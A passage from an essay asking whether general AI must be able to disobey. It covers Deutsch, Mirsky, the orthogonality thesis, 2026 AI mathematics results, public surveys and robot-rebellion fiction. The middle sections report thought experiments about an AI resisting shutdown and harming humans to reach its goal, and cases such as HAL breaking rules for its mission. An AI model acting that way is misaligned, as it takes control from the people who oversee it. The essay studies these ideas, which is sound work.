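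His other reassurance concerns machines that are never given their freedom. He writes that the more a mind is forced into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. So a machine obsessed with a single goal should be too stupid to cause a catastrophe. This reassurance holds only if a fixed goal does have that effect.

### Declining an order for the sake of the mission

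Mirsky's claim is much weaker than Deutsch's, though her term "intelligent disobedience" sounds like support for it. She has in mind machines that decline an order for the sake of their standing objective, or "persistent mission". Medical software should alert a physician who seems to have prescribed the wrong dose. A guide robot might propose another route because its handler can't manage a crossing further ahead, even though the next turn is safe.

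Mirsky also discusses the time ChatGPT became so agreeable that Altman called it "too sycophanty and annoying". OpenAI responded by adding checks for flattery to its quality testing. She treats the correction as a modest kind of disobedience, since the system now ignores the user's unspoken wish to be agreed with.

OpenAI could test for this kind of disobedience, as a guide-dog school can test whether a dog will refuse to walk into traffic. The test isn't paradoxical when somebody else has decided what the disobedience is for. Mirsky recommends designing machines that sometimes say no, as a good teammate does. That recommendation doesn't imply that a machine that always said yes would lack general intelligence.

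Deutsch and Mirsky do agree that an agent must understand an instruction in order to disobey it. Mirsky cites work by the roboticists Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz, who argue for this condition. By that standard, the oversized Socrates was a mistake rather than an act of disobedience.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) offers closer support, on the face of it. It examines a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means something like a human mind, only better at nearly everything. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence,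 which is skill at finding ways to reach a given end, as in Legg and Hutter's definition.

Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence can step outside the task in front of it. They too use the example of chess, in which an adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. This comparison helps their argument less than it seems to, because their general rethinks everything except the goal of winning the war, which somebody else set.

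Müller and Cannon's better example is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a system suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

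They claim only that an AGI would be able to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them, not that it must disobey anyone. They also don't conclude that AI is safe, because a highly capable system with merely instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### The orthogonality thesis

The main reply to Müller and Cannon, and to Deutsch, is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and goals to the axes of a graph, where a position on one does not fix a position on the other. For example, a brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies this to AGI, concluding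 that a definition based on ability leaves the system's goals open.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) responds to the AlphaGo+++ example with the reasoning behind the view Totschnig questions, that a rational machine would keep its final goal however deeply it reflected. A machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for deciding, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge the switch by whether it leads to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal.

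Häggström answers the complaint that some thoughts are arbitrarily out of reach by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent finds it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, a machine that measures value only in games of Go can understand the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility" and judge it false by its own measure.

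Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine took up ecosystem preservation, and promised it many more paperclips if it agreed, the first machine would agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips. He also leaves some questions open because, if there are objective moral truths, a clever enough machine might discover them and be moved by them.

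Häggström's reply depends on the machine having one clear final goal. Many people don't seem to have one, and Häggström says it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all. He attributes people's habit of trying out different aims in life partly to confusion about what they want, whereas Deutsch would call it thinking. A machine with a jumble of half-formed aims might well behave more like Deutsch's AGI than like the paperclip maker. Häggström shows that a general intelligence with a fixed goal is a coherent idea, but not that anyone's training methods will produce one.

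*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two readings of the orthogonality thesis. The modest reading is that few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The ambitious reading is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The modest reading is enough to answer Deutsch's claim about what an AGI *must* be.

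*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a fair point about organisms, but it would apply to built machines only if evolution's route to intelligence were the only one.

The thesis doesn't imply that an AGI would be obedient, either. The paperclip maker would have good reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. According to the thesis, a general intelligence need not choose its own goals. Deutsch must answer with a prediction that a mind with fixed goals would not be much good at discovering things.

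### The mathematics of 2026

Deutsch made the prediction specific when he talked to Naval about chatbots and mathematics, saying, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He added that he didn't think they would prove it "or anything like it". The conjecture, usually called the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved it. The proof was 17 million lines long, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof-checkers.

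Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and did not just type "Solve Riemann". He thinks current AI could not have done it alone.

OpenAI's results from October involved far less guidance. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and that the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), wrote that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which makes the success rate roughly one in eleven. Deutsch claimed that such systems can't do this kind of thing at all, so even a low success rate is enough to refute the claim.

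Each case answers an objection to the other. A sceptic can say that OpenAI's model solved whichever problems happened to suit it. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The sceptic can still point to Alpöge's part in that proof, but nobody had a similar role in most of the problems OpenAI's model solved.

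Other results fit the pattern. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is more than fifty years old, after its users told it not to give up. The conjecture is that in every network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* says that a leading research journal would have published an earlier ChatGPT result, on a problem of Paul Erdős's, if a human had found it.

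*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a physics benchmark that Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from unpublished findings, so that no model could have read the answers. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them.

In all these cases people chose the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. For a proof in Lean, the standard of success was also fixed in advance, and a computer could apply it. At least in mathematics, these conditions did not prevent discovery, although Deutsch thought they would shut off the ideas a thinker needs.

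Altman's test may need more freedom than proving a stated theorem, since part of finding a new physical theory is deciding what the question is. The evidence on this is still thin. Altman shared a paper, released on 25 November 2026, that claimed to quantise gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. The physicist Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, writes that it "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. It takes an approach whose original version stalled in the 1980s, and it sidesteps, assumes away or leaves out the old difficulties. He does think it likely that AI will get there eventually.

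### What Deutsch could answer

He could say that the creativity was Alpöge's. This is somewhat persuasive for the Riemann hypothesis, but much less so for a manuscript that came from one prompt. If only choosing the problem counts as creative, then a doctoral student who proves a theorem her supervisor suggested has not been creative either, which few mathematicians would accept.

He could say that a proof is not an explanation. This is closer to his own theory, and the facts supported it at first. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. Within days, however, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according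 to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The shorter proof is still long and may not explain why the hypothesis is true, but it is harder to dismiss for its length alone.

This answer also changes the test after the fact, because Deutsch had asked for a proof and said nothing about understanding it. He can't easily treat mathematics as a special case, because he told Naval that it differs from other fields in its subject matter but that people create knowledge of it the same way they do in physics or psychology.

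Or he could say that the systems did not choose their problems. This answer best fits his reply to Altman, and no proof that somebody asked for could overturn it. He could also still say that present systems are not people and that nobody wrongs them by giving them orders. But he began by arguing that a machine needs to choose its own aims *in order to* create knowledge. If machines can create knowledge without choosing their aims, then choosing them is an extra condition that he can include in his definition of AGI but others can leave out. He would also lose one of his reasons for not worrying about single-minded machines, that they would be bad at solving hard problems.

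His remaining option is to concede, as he said he would, but he would still have to decide what he was wrong about. If the systems that produced these proofs are thinkers in his full sense, then developers have built a DATA by the method he said they would have to drop, and by his own principles they owe it rights. If the systems are not thinkers in that sense, then creative discovery doesn't require the ability to disobey.

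## What the public takes AI and AGI to be

Few people have read Deutsch, but someone could arrive at a definition of AGI like his by assuming that anything as clever as a person must also want things. Surveys show fairly well what people think of when they hear "AI". They show much less about "AGI", which few pollsters have asked the public about.

### First associations

In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" and sorted their open-ended answers into categories (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Twenty-nine per cent named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator". Seven per cent thought first of images and videos, 6 per cent of generative AI or large language models, and 3 per cent of search engines. So at least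 45 per cent thought first of something they could already use.

The 8 per cent is a poor measure of how many people imagine a machine revolt. It groups people who think of a welding arm in a car factory with people who think of the Terminator. It may also miss people who had a revolt in mind, since 4 per cent gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology, and about 39 per cent of the sample fell outside the categories in Pew's report. Because Pew asked for a technology, someone who believes that a *real* AI would have a will of its own could still naturally answer "ChatGPT".

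Interviews can get closer to what people have in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured when answering. Most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured AI in abstract or futuristic terms unconnected with anything they used. Second Raven doesn't say how many people were in this last group, which is the most likely to include those who picture machines with wills of their own.

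In the interviews, 62 per cent of people who considered only AI's effects on individuals said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, compared with 31 per cent of those who also considered its effects on society. The second group talked mostly about jobs, privacy, misinformation and large companies taking most of the gains. People can worry about all of these while assuming that AI will do exactly what its owners want.

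### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave people more room to say what they take AI to be. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month, with some gaps, through the online platform Prolific. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 themes. The table shows eight of them.

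| Theme | Share of metaphors | What people compared AI to |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | A spare brain for solving problems, or a human brain without the emotions |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, but with the answer already picked out |
| Assistant | 8% | An employee who takes on tasks and sometimes gets them wrong |
| Robot | 8% | A machine that processes information but has no feelings, or the Terminator |
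| Genie | 4% | A genie, a wizard, a fortune-teller |
| Child | 4% | A learner who absorbs whatever is nearby |
| Lifeform | 2% | A plant or an ecosystem that keeps growing |

Most of these comparisons are to things that serve people. A genie is powerful and a little alarming, but it grants wishes. One participant chose it because it "can create positive and negative things", which is close to the idea of an obedient system that can still do harm. Children often disobey, but the people who compared AI to a child mostly wrote about how it learns and grows.

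The lifeform theme comes closest to independence. Cheng and colleagues describe it as covering things that can spread and grow, "potentially beyond human control". But their printed examples are a plant that uses the resources around it to produce a flower or fruit, and a tree of knowledge that keeps expanding, and a plant can grow out of control without wanting anything. Some of the animal metaphors, which make up another 2 per cent, suggest revolt more clearly. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, and another to a loving dog that might suddenly bite.

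Over the study period, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like on the researchers' measure, which uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. Comparing AI to an obedient servant would presumably score about as high as comparing it to a rebel, so the rise doesn't show that more people think AI has a will of its own.

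People seem to have increasingly thought of AI as being like a helpful human. Metaphors of a friend, teacher or assistant became more common, while those of a computer or search engine declined. But comparisons to robots and gods also became more common. A measure of warmth, meaning how kind and trustworthy the metaphors made AI sound, rose by 41 per cent, and a measure of competence fell by 8 per cent.

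The wording of the question probably reduced the number of answers that described AI as a rebel. People asked how AI *works* will tend to describe a mechanism, and anyone worried about what AI might want would have to bring that up unprompted. The answers also stop in August 2024, so they can't show whether the AI agents of the past two years have changed people's views.

### Robots, and machines that think for themselves

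Before chatbots were common, people mentioned robots more often when describing AI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" Of the 622 people who answered, 25 per cent mentioned robots, and 42 per cent gave a definition the researchers considered plausible, in which computers do something like thinking, learning or making decisions.

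That 25 per cent is not directly comparable with Pew's 8 per cent. Cave and colleagues counted any mention of robots in a free description by British respondents, while Pew recorded the first technology that Americans thought of. Chatbots may well have replaced robots in people's minds, but we can't establish that from these two figures, and the robot theme grew within the American metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected.

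Mentioning a robot is also little evidence of what a respondent thinks about obedience. Cave and colleagues disliked this answer because many robots aren't very intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. Only 14 of the 622 respondents mentioned fiction, and two of those named "The Terminator". About 12 per cent included a hope or a fear. One worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Others wrote only "scary" or "creepy", without saying why.

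Descriptions of AI as independent are equally hard to interpret. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed people in eight countries, who often described AI as computers or robots that think independently, learn or perform human tasks. An Australian called it "a machine that can think for itself", which could mean that the machine governs itself or only that it operates without human intervention.

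Another respondent in the same survey gave the Boeing 737 Max as a bad example of AI, because the aircraft "made decisions on their own" and two of them crashed. The software pushed the plane's nose down in response to false sensor readings. It was following its programming and had no purpose of its own. The respondent presumably meant that the pilots hadn't ordered the dive, which is a dangerous form of operational autonomy. A researcher who coded every use of "on its own" as a belief that machines have wills would greatly overestimate how many people believe this.

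### The "Uprising" label

The survey by Cave and colleagues also appears to provide direct evidence that some people believe in a machine revolt. They tested eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and called one of the fearful ones "Uprising". Of their respondents, 44 per cent had come across it, 45 per cent were concerned about it, and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true, while 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

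But the statement that people judged, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", doesn't mention an uprising. The label "uprising" comes from earlier work by Cave and Dihal, who pair each hope about AI with a matching fear. They pair "Dominance", the hope of using AI to strengthen a country's defences, with the fear that this power will turn on the people who hold it.

A computer could become more powerful than people without disobeying anyone. Someone might agree with the statement because computers already calculate faster than humans, or because they expect software to decide who gets a job or a loan. A trading system that moved more money than any banker would fit the statement even if it followed all of its owner's instructions exactly.

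Some respondents surely did imagine a revolt. Each judged all eight statements, including one about smarter weapons, which may have pushed a few towards a violent reading. The results don't show how many read it that way, so the 30 per cent is the share who thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people. To find out how many expect a rebellion, the researchers would have had to ask whether the computers would act against the people in charge of them.

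### Intelligence without free will

The most useful evidence on whether people bundle intelligence with a will comes from a survey mainly about consciousness. In May 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They assigned each person at random to one of three concepts (agency, consciousness or sentience) and asked which of eight mental capacities it requires. They then asked everyone for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have each capacity. Some of the answers were:

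| Capacity | Agency requires it: public | Agency requires it: researchers | AI had it by 2024: public | AI had it by 2024: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | 72% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Self-awareness | 71% | 54% | 11% | 8% |
| Motivation and action | 69% | 71% | 14% | 26% |
| Intelligence | 66% | 66% | 59% | 40% |

The public was much more likely than the researchers to say that agency requires free will, which the survey defined as forming intentions and making decisions freely. The gap was smaller for consciousness, where 59 per cent of the public and 49 per cent of the researchers said free will is required. These answers don't on their own show what people think *intelligence* requires.

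In 2024, 59 per cent of the public thought AI already had intelligence, but only 10 per cent thought it already had free will. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, about 49 per cent credited AI with intelligence but not free will. Another 35 per cent said AI would never have free will, while only 6 per cent said it would never have intelligence. By the same reasoning, at least 29 per cent must expect AI to be intelligent but never have free will.

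This result is relevant to AGI because Dreksler and colleagues' survey defined intelligence as being "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments", which is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's phrase. A person who thinks a machine fits that description but has no free will believes that general intelligence, defined this way, can exist without self-government.

People may not have applied that definition carefully. The public was more likely than the researchers to say that the AI of 2024 already met it, so many people may have been thinking of something less demanding than success across a wide variety of environments. Dreksler and colleagues also found that only about half of each group thought consciousness requires subjective experience, although philosophers often treat the two as the same thing. They suggest that respondents may have used the words differently from philosophers,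 or may not have thought about the definitions in much depth. Either could also be true of the answers about free will.

The researchers also listed 13 tasks and asked which ones an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Excluding people who answered "I don't know", 73 per cent of the public said an AI would need it to work as a therapist, 65 per cent to act as a fair judge and 62 per cent to write a complex book, but only 33 per cent to develop a scientific theory and 21 per cent to accumulate vast wealth. People seem to link subjective experience much more to work that depends on understanding other people than to intellectual or economic achievement. Subjective experience isn't the same as will, but these answers give little support to the idea that people think every kind of human-level performance needs a human-like mind.

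### The missing survey about AGI

No published study appears to have asked the general public to define AGI in their own words. Pollsters who ask about very capable machines usually describe the machine themselves, which makes answers easier to compare but hides what people would have assumed without the description.

Even polls about ordinary AI often define it for respondents. Before asking Americans how much they knew about AI, Quinnipiac University (2026) described it as technology that lets computers complete tasks people typically do, such as creating text and making decisions. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, an earlier survey of the American public, defined the machine by the tasks it could perform, then asked how likely it was to be built within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both definitions concern capability, so anyone who thought a true AI must also have a will had to set that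 view aside to answer.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey came closer, because it used the term AGI without explaining it. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) defined "sentience", "robots/AIs", "large language models" and other terms for their American respondents, but not AGI. They deliberately left some terms undefined, because they consider differences in interpretation part of the public opinion they want to track. In a 2023 supplement with 1,099 respondents, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years and human-level AI in five.

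This result is odd if people use the terms as researchers do, since most published definitions put AGI at about human level. It would be even odder if people took AGI to mean human-level ability plus a will, because that should take longer to build than human-level ability alone. The respondents may have thought of AGI as less than human-level, perhaps as a slightly better chatbot, and many were probably guessing.

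Most people may not know the term AGI. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS, a very large AI research conference, what the abbreviation stands for. Only 63 per cent knew, and one wrong guess was "Amazon general intelligence". After trying the question on people in the street, the author expected almost no ordinary Americans to know, so the poll of them described superhuman AI instead of using the abbreviation. In mid-2025 a quarter of respondents thought such a system would one day be possible, and 35 per cent did when the author repeated the poll some months later.

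These were informal samples, and the post doesn't give the size of the street sample. Knowing what the letters stand for is also different from knowing what the term means. Still, if a third of the people at a specialist conference can't expand the abbreviation, a poll asking the public to define it would get many guesses.

Experts have been asked about AGI more often, though not always in ways that show what they take it to be. In autumn 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* collected forecasts from 231 experts and analysts on whether AGI would be in wide use by 2040. The centre gave them a description of AGI based on human cognitive abilities and did not ask for written answers about it.

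The missing study wouldn't be hard to run. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked 200 US adults what "social intelligence" in an AI meant to them before showing them any list of features. The participants then rated current AI agents on a set of features, including whether they "follow their own intentions". A study of AGI could likewise ask for people's own definitions first, then ask whether a machine that did everything a person can do, but only on request, would count. Pilot studies have examined what people mean by machine "autonomy", but that is a different question from what they think general intelligence requires.

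Without such a study, researchers have to guess how far ideas about AGI affect other results. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), based on a two-wave survey, warns that people who object to AI making decisions may be imagining "more autonomous general intelligence" rather than the statistical models now in wide use. This is possible, but the researchers did not ask respondents what they imagined.

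### How common is the bundled definition?

The bundled view can hardly be a widespread definition of AGI if most people have never heard the term. It might be more common as an unspoken assumption about any truly intelligent machine. In the forecasts that Dreksler and colleagues collected, about 49 per cent of the public credited AI with intelligence but not free will, so at most about 51 per cent could consistently hold that intelligence requires free will.

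The true share is probably well below that ceiling. The remaining 51 per cent includes everyone who thought the AI of 2024 was not yet intelligent, many of whom may simply have found it unreliable. It also includes people who think AI has both intelligence and free will but don't believe that one requires the other. Someone could also believe that an intelligent machine must have free will without believing that it must be able to rebel, since a person with free will can choose to cooperate.

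Nobody has measured how common that last belief is. Few people described AI as a rebel in their own words, which suggests that only a small minority hold it. This is weak evidence, though, because people were describing the AI they knew. Someone who calls ChatGPT a calculator might give a very different description of a machine that was as intelligent as a person.

The wording of the question could also change the answer. Seventy-two per cent of the public associate "agency" with free will, so describing AGI as a machine with agency might persuade people that it has a will when describing its abilities would not. Companies now sell "AI agents" to millions of customers, some of whom may make the same connection. Others may take an agent to be someone who follows a client's instructions, as a travel agent does.

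## Machine rebellion in fiction and in the news

The idea that a thinking machine will turn on its owners is much older than the term AGI. The word "robot" comes from a play about such a revolt.

### "R.U.R." and the first robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play "R.U.R." in 1920, and it opened the following January. The title stands for "Rossum's Universal Robots", a company that manufactures artificial workers. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The robots look like people and are made of a synthetic living substance rather than metal. They do most of the world's work until they rise up and kill everyone except one man.

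Early in the play, the company's managers assure a visitor, Helena Glory, that robots have no will or feelings. They admit that a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. They call this "robot's cramp", regard it as a manufacturing fault and scrap the robot. Helena says it is the soul, and the characters can't tell from the behaviour alone who is right.

Later events support Helena's view. She persuades one of the company's scientists to make some robots more like people, and one of these, Radius, stops working. He tells her that robots are stronger and more skilful than people, and that he wants to be a master, not to have one. He later becomes a leader of the revolt. The audience sees a machine acquire something like a mind, refuse orders and then rebel, and could easily conclude that each step leads to the next.

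Čapek is less definite. Other characters point out that the scientist altered only a few hundred robots, far too few to explain a worldwide revolt. At the end, two robots convince the last man alive that they have souls when each offers to die in the other's place. But later storytellers kept the revolt. Singler (2018), in *AI slaves*, sees its influence in the "Terminator" and "Matrix" films and other stories of a robot apocalypse.

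Some famous machines in fiction do harm without rebelling in this sense. In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch selenium endangers two men by circling the selenium pool instead, because their order and its built-in rule to protect itself cancel each other out. In the film "2001: A Space Odyssey", the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, but it tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Its stated motive is closer to breaking rules to complete a task than to rebelling. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) nevertheless lists the film with "R.U.R." and "The Terminator" as fantasies of machines "rising up against us".

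### Why servitude seems incompatible with a mind

Manufactured servants go back much further than "R.U.R.". Singler's examples include the golden handmaids of the Greek god Hephaestus, the golem of Jewish mysticism, and the angels and demons that sixteenth-century magicians tried to summon. The magicians used a special language, and people believed a mistake in it could be fatal because the spirits would become uncontrollable. The danger in that case came from a badly worded command rather than a servant's wish to be free.

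Advertisers later made the comparison with slavery openly. Singler quotes a 1950s advertisement promising that "by 1965, slavery will be back", with robots as the slaves. She thinks that selling AI as a way out of drudgery still leads people to fear rebellion, "because we understand servitude as antithetical to minds". In her view, people commonly assume both that AI developers are working towards minds and that minds want to be free. Anyone who accepts both assumptions will expect a revolt to become more likely as AI gets cleverer.

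Singler describes these assumptions without defending them, and either could be false. Developers might build a very capable system that isn't a mind in the relevant sense. They might also build a mind that wants to do what they ask, since the human desire for freedom comes from human evolution and upbringing.

Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* compares fictional robot uprisings with the long history of slave revolts. She observes that people who achieved a life of ease did so by making an exploited underclass work for them. Replacing that underclass with machines raises no comparable ethical problem if the machines supply only physical power, but it does if they have mental faculties. Enslaved people were right to rebel, so intelligent machines might be justified in rebelling too. *AI Narratives*, Resenha Crítica's review of the book containing the chapter, describes Dihal as exploring the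 grey area between a person and a thing.

Dihal starts with a machine that has a mind and asks what it would be entitled to do. It doesn't follow that such a machine *would* rebel, or that a machine that never rebels has no mind. The history of slavery is strong evidence against the last inference. Most enslaved people never took part in an armed revolt, often because the reprisals were savage, and nobody could reasonably conclude that they lacked minds or wanted to be slaves.

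Dihal's own examples suggest that conversation, as well as disobedience, may reveal a mind. Besides "R.U.R." and the film "Blade Runner", she discusses Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, in which Socrates lives in a city that depends on robot labour. He becomes convinced that the robots can think when one of them answers his questions.

### Intelligence as a claim to rule

Singler's explanation depends on a servant who resents serving, whereas Cave thinks people fear intelligent machines as natural masters. He traces this fear to the use of "intelligence" to justify power. Aristotle held that those who possess reason should rule, and that someone who lacks it "is a slave by nature". Cave writes that for most of the next two thousand years, Europeans put more weight on piety, and rulers appealed to inheritance or divine right. Aristotle's argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century,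 when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rule with rule by the talented and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest.

The science of intelligence developed alongside the same idea. Francis Galton, who tried to show in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary, also coined the term "eugenics". The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test in 1905 to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking people. They tested 1.75 million US Army recruits during the First World War. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank "races" by intelligence in an influential book, but later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

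In an earlier essay, *Intelligence*, Cave wrote that calling someone intelligent is "always also a judgment on what they are permitted to do". If superior intelligence brings a right to rule, a machine cleverer than any human has a claim to rule humans. Radius reasons similarly when he tells Helena that robots can do more than people and that he wants to be master. Cave thinks this also helps explain the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belong to affluent white men. The old ranking put such men at the top, so they have the most to lose if something else outranks them.

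Cave offers this as a line of enquiry and supports it with history, not with evidence about what people think today. If he is right, people who believe that the most intelligent should be in charge will tend to fear superintelligence more than people who don't, which a survey could check. His history also doesn't settle whether the fear is reasonable. Someone may be afraid because of an inherited belief about who should rule, or because of an argument such as instrumental convergence, and people's fear doesn't make that argument any weaker.

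### What researchers count in AI news

Rebellion is less central to the news than to films. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed studies and found that journalists mostly present AI positively and from an economic angle, although they often speculate about the future and have become more critical as people use AI more. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three leading US newspapers and found that their tone was cautious and that they paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures.

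Researchers can't tell from a story's tone whether it gives AI its own aims, because a positive story can still present AI as having a will and a frightening one can be about job losses. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried several other measures on 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to find the headlines in which AI, or a named model, performed the action, and sorted the verbs into human and non-human actions. They also asked GPT-4o four yes-or-no questions about each headline, including whether it represented AI as something that "can uprise and escape human control".

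Sanguinetti and Palomo combined nine measures into an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the unease that comes from portraying AI as an alien force independent of people. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by about 11 per cent overall, falling by 7 per cent in the national papers and rising by 61 per cent in the regional ones.

These figures don't show how many headlines portrayed a rebellion. The answers to the four questions were combined into a single measure of negative topics, so a headline about ChatGPT replacing copywriters counted the same as one about an uprising. The index also included pronouns, ease of reading and the future tense. The rise in the regional papers is more relevant, since it came mainly from negative topics, human-like verbs and headlines with AI as the agent. But a headline's grammar is weak evidence that it attributes a motive to AI. In "Storm destroys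 bridge", the storm is the agent, but readers don't think it intended the damage.

Other studies count human-like language more generally. *AnthroScore* (2024) uses the same "he or she" versus "it" measure as the study of Americans' metaphors. By that measure, news headlines describe AI in more human-like terms than research abstracts do, and verbs such as "say", "beat" and "fool" are typical of the most human-like wording. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counts only sentences in which AI actively thinks or communicates. Phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became much more common after ChatGPT's launch, which is unsurprising because reporters need verbs to describe a chatbot producing sentences.

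Words that seem to describe AI as human tend to look less human in context. News From The States reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even "learns" did not always imply that the technology was like a person. By contrast, de Haan (2025), in a master's thesis on 23,000 news articles and 3.4 million tweets, uses "agentic framing" for any language that attributes human-like autonomy, cognition or emotion to AI. This includes saying that a chatbot "understands" a question or "wants" to be free.

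For a study of news in Singapore, three coders read 336 articles about chatbots, virtual assistants and similar systems, published on three news websites between 2001 and September 2023. Only 9.2 per cent mentioned that AI could make decisions or perform tasks without direct human instructions, and the share fell from 12.1 per cent before 2023 to 2.9 per cent in 2023. More than 60 per cent of the articles described the AI as an assistant.

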